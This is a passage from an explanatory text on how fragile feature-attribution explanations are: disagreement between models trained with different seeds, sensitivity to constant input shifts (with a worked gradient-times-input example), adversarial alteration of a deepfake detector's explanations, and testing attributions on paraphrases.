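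The same thing can happen between copies of a model trained with different seeds. If two words are almost equally good evidence, a tiny difference between the copies can decide which word gets the whole score. Nearly identical models can then produce maps with nothing in common, so low agreement between maps doesn't necessarily mean that the models differ in any important way.

Some methods give different scores after changes that have no effect on the output. Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2019, as Neely and colleagues note, that attributions can change when someone transforms the inputs and adjusts the model to match. A microphone that adds a constant to every sample can cause this without any adjustment if the model's output doesn't depend on the constant. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂ and the input (3, 1), gradient times input gives 3 and −1. Adding 10 to both samples leaves the output at 2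 but changes the scores to 13 and −11. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores. Subtracting the recording's average level before scoring it removes the effect of the constant.

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows that someone can also deliberately alter the explanation of a deepfake detector's decision without changing the decision.

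Paraphrases are harder to test because the words change. If "the film was dull" becomes "the movie was boring", the user has to match "dull" with "boring" before comparing scores. A higher score for "boring" could be an error, or it could correctly reflect a larger effect on the model's output. Atanasova and colleagues made a looser comparison, testing whether texts that produced similar activations in one model also got similar attributions. The correlations were low to moderate, but the texts were not paraphrases. A stricter test would use paraphrases that change one word at a time and measure both the score of each version of the word and the effect of hiding it.
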